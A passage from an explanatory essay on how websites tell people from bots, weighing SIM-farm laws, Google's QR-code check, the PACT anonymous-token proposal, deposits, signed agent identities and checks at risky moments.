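Laws can also target attackers without making honest users pass another check. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of codes from Russian numbers but still sold codes from other countries.

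Vendors' interests are harder to weigh. Google introduced the QR code at its Google Cloud Next conference, along with tools for measuring and controlling AI agents. Zhen said the underlying system already protected more than 14 million domains. Google's business benefits from a new threat that only a company with such broad coverage can see. But Google moved existing reCAPTCHA customers to the new product without changing the price, so the launch wasn't simply a way to charge them more.

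Critics suspect that Google wants control over which devices and software people use. Doctorow counts the QR code among innovations that have much to do with keeping users in a "walled garden". *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), by a Mozilla engineer, makes much the same criticism of device attestation in general, though Mozilla makes a browser that competes with Google's and Apple's. The timing gives the critics some support, because Apple launched its tokens in 2022 and Google proposed Web Environment Integrity in 2023, before solvers like Halligan could handle many kinds of puzzle. But specialised programs had been solving picture grids since 2016, so the companies did face a real problem. Google also still lets people choose a puzzle instead of the QR code, which would be odd if control were its main aim, though it could withdraw that option later.

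Another cause, according to Mozilla, is that browsers have been blocking trackers and hiding the details websites relied on to tell visitors apart. This moved the bell curve for real people closer to the one for fakes, which had also been moving closer. Many sites responded by asking for an email address, requiring a log-in through another company or telling visitors to turn off their VPN, a service that hides where they connect from.

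The causes therefore differ by check. Attacks explain a good deal about puzzles and texted codes, but laws better explain the recent face checks in Britain and Mexico. The dates don't show whether security or commercial motives led to device attestation, since a company can have both at the same time.

### Limiting what each visitor can do

If a check is too strict for honest users and too weak for attackers, a service might try a different approach. Mozilla argues that bots do most of their harm by acting on a scale that people can't match. If so, a website only has to limit how much any one visitor can do, without needing to know who the visitor is or even whether the visitor is human.

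A limit needs something scarce behind it, or an attacker will simply come back as a new visitor. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was developing a system for this with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify, according to ai.rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026). The system, Private Access Control Tokens or PACT, would work roughly like this:

1. A company that knows the visitor, perhaps because they pay for a subscription, gives their browser some tokens. Mozilla calls this company an anchor.
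2. At a new website, the browser exchanges a token for a credential containing a hidden counter. The website learns that one of the anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one.
3. At each visit, the website can raise or lower the counter without seeing its value. If the visitor misbehaves, it can refuse to renew the credential.

An AI agent could carry its owner's credential and would share the owner's limit. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a draft standard, describes the general design. Mozilla says many details remain open and the whole system still needs a rigorous security analysis.

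Its privacy protection keeps the website from telling a strong anchor from a weak one, so the website has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, in practice one that suits the weakest anchor. Mozilla calls phone numbers "naturally scarce", but the Cambridge index lists a British code at 10 cents. Suppose each phone number earns one credential, and each credential allows 100 requests a day. An attacker would then need 10,000 numbers, costing $1,000, to make a million requests a day. That would stop a lot of spam but not a well-funded scraper. Mozilla proposes that websites pool encrypted reports to find out which anchors vouch for abusers, and drop those anchors.

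ai.rud.is predicts that attackers will farm tokens and that companies will respond by tying them to approved hardware, which would bring back device attestation. The same critic worries about archives, security researchers and users of the Tor privacy browser, who may have no anchor to vouch for them. Mozilla's answer is that such visitors could still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account, as they do now. Bots could do so too, so a website that keeps this option hasn't escaped the old problem.

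### Fees and deposits

Charging for entry uses the break-even condition directly. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) describe a version of the anchor system for bots in which an anchor might, for example, require a $100 payment before vouching for an operator. They warn that one bot can get several credentials where registration is cheap, and that two bots that visit different sites can share their credentials to get around the limits.

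A company that runs bots can afford $100, but people browsing the web can't pay nearly that much at every site. A spammer will pay 10 cents to leave comments he can sell for more, while a reader who wants to correct a date in an article probably won't pay even that.

A deposit is fairer, since honest users usually get it back. Say a website takes $5 and keeps it if it judges an account abusive. If it catches 90% of abusers and wrongly accuses 2% of honest users, abusers lose an average of $4.50 and honest users an average of 10 cents. But the honest users' losses all fall on the one in fifty who loses the full $5. The website also profits from each accusation, so somebody else would need to hear appeals. And $5 means much more to some people than to others, which makes a deposit a poor choice for anything everyone needs to use.

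### Signed identities for agents

Another way to ask less of people is to have programs identify themselves. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, the company behind a bot or AI agent publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent signs its requests with the matching secret key. The website receiving a request fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then recognise the agent on its next visit, which it can't do reliably by name because any program could copy the name.

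This would help a shop that wants to admit well-known shopping agents without loosening its checks on everyone else. Akamai, which carries traffic for many websites, says in *The new reality of automated traffic* that its customers can already allow, challenge, delay or block bots with valid signatures.

However, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) states in its current draft that a valid signature gives no information about who operates an agent or whether the agent is benign. An agent with a bad reputation can switch to a new address, and signing is optional. The draft is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised". A ticket tout's program will leave its requests unsigned and pose as a person, so websites still need a way to judge unsigned visitors. A signature also doesn't identify the customer an agent is working for.

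Adoption has been slow. The charter of the Internet Engineering Task Force's working group set April 2026 as the date for submitting finished specifications, but the first draft under the group's own name is from September. Search Engine Journal reports that Google describes its use of the protocol as experimental and doesn't sign every request.

If signatures catch on, websites may start to turn away any program without a recognised one. According to Crawlbase (2026), Cloudflare began accepting the signatures on 1 July 2025, the same day it started blocking AI crawlers by default and opened a trial in which websites could charge them. Crawlbase sells web scraping, so it has reason to dislike all three changes. But the concern goes beyond commercial interests. The charter warns against creating bottlenecks, and Rescorla and Barnes propose anonymous credentials partly so that websites can't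 single out individual bots. The drawback of their design is that it also prevents websites from keeping a list of bots they trust.

### Checking only when something is at stake

A website can also let people browse freely and check them only when they change a password, send money or buy a scarce ticket. If one visit in 50 includes one of these actions, 98% of visits need no check. As with background scoring, fraudsters make up a larger share of the people checked than of all visitors.

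Checking visitors at risky moments works best when the harm happens in one step. It does little against someone who copies a whole website page by page, or who sells likes from thousands of accounts, because no single action looks risky. A website can spot these patterns only by watching what visitors do between the risky moments. Zhen presents this monitoring as a strength of Google's system. Such a system shows people fewer checks but records more of what they do.

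The timing is also bad for people who fail a check. A customer turned away by a shop can go elsewhere, but someone who fails a face check while transferring a house deposit may have only a few hours to find another way to pay.
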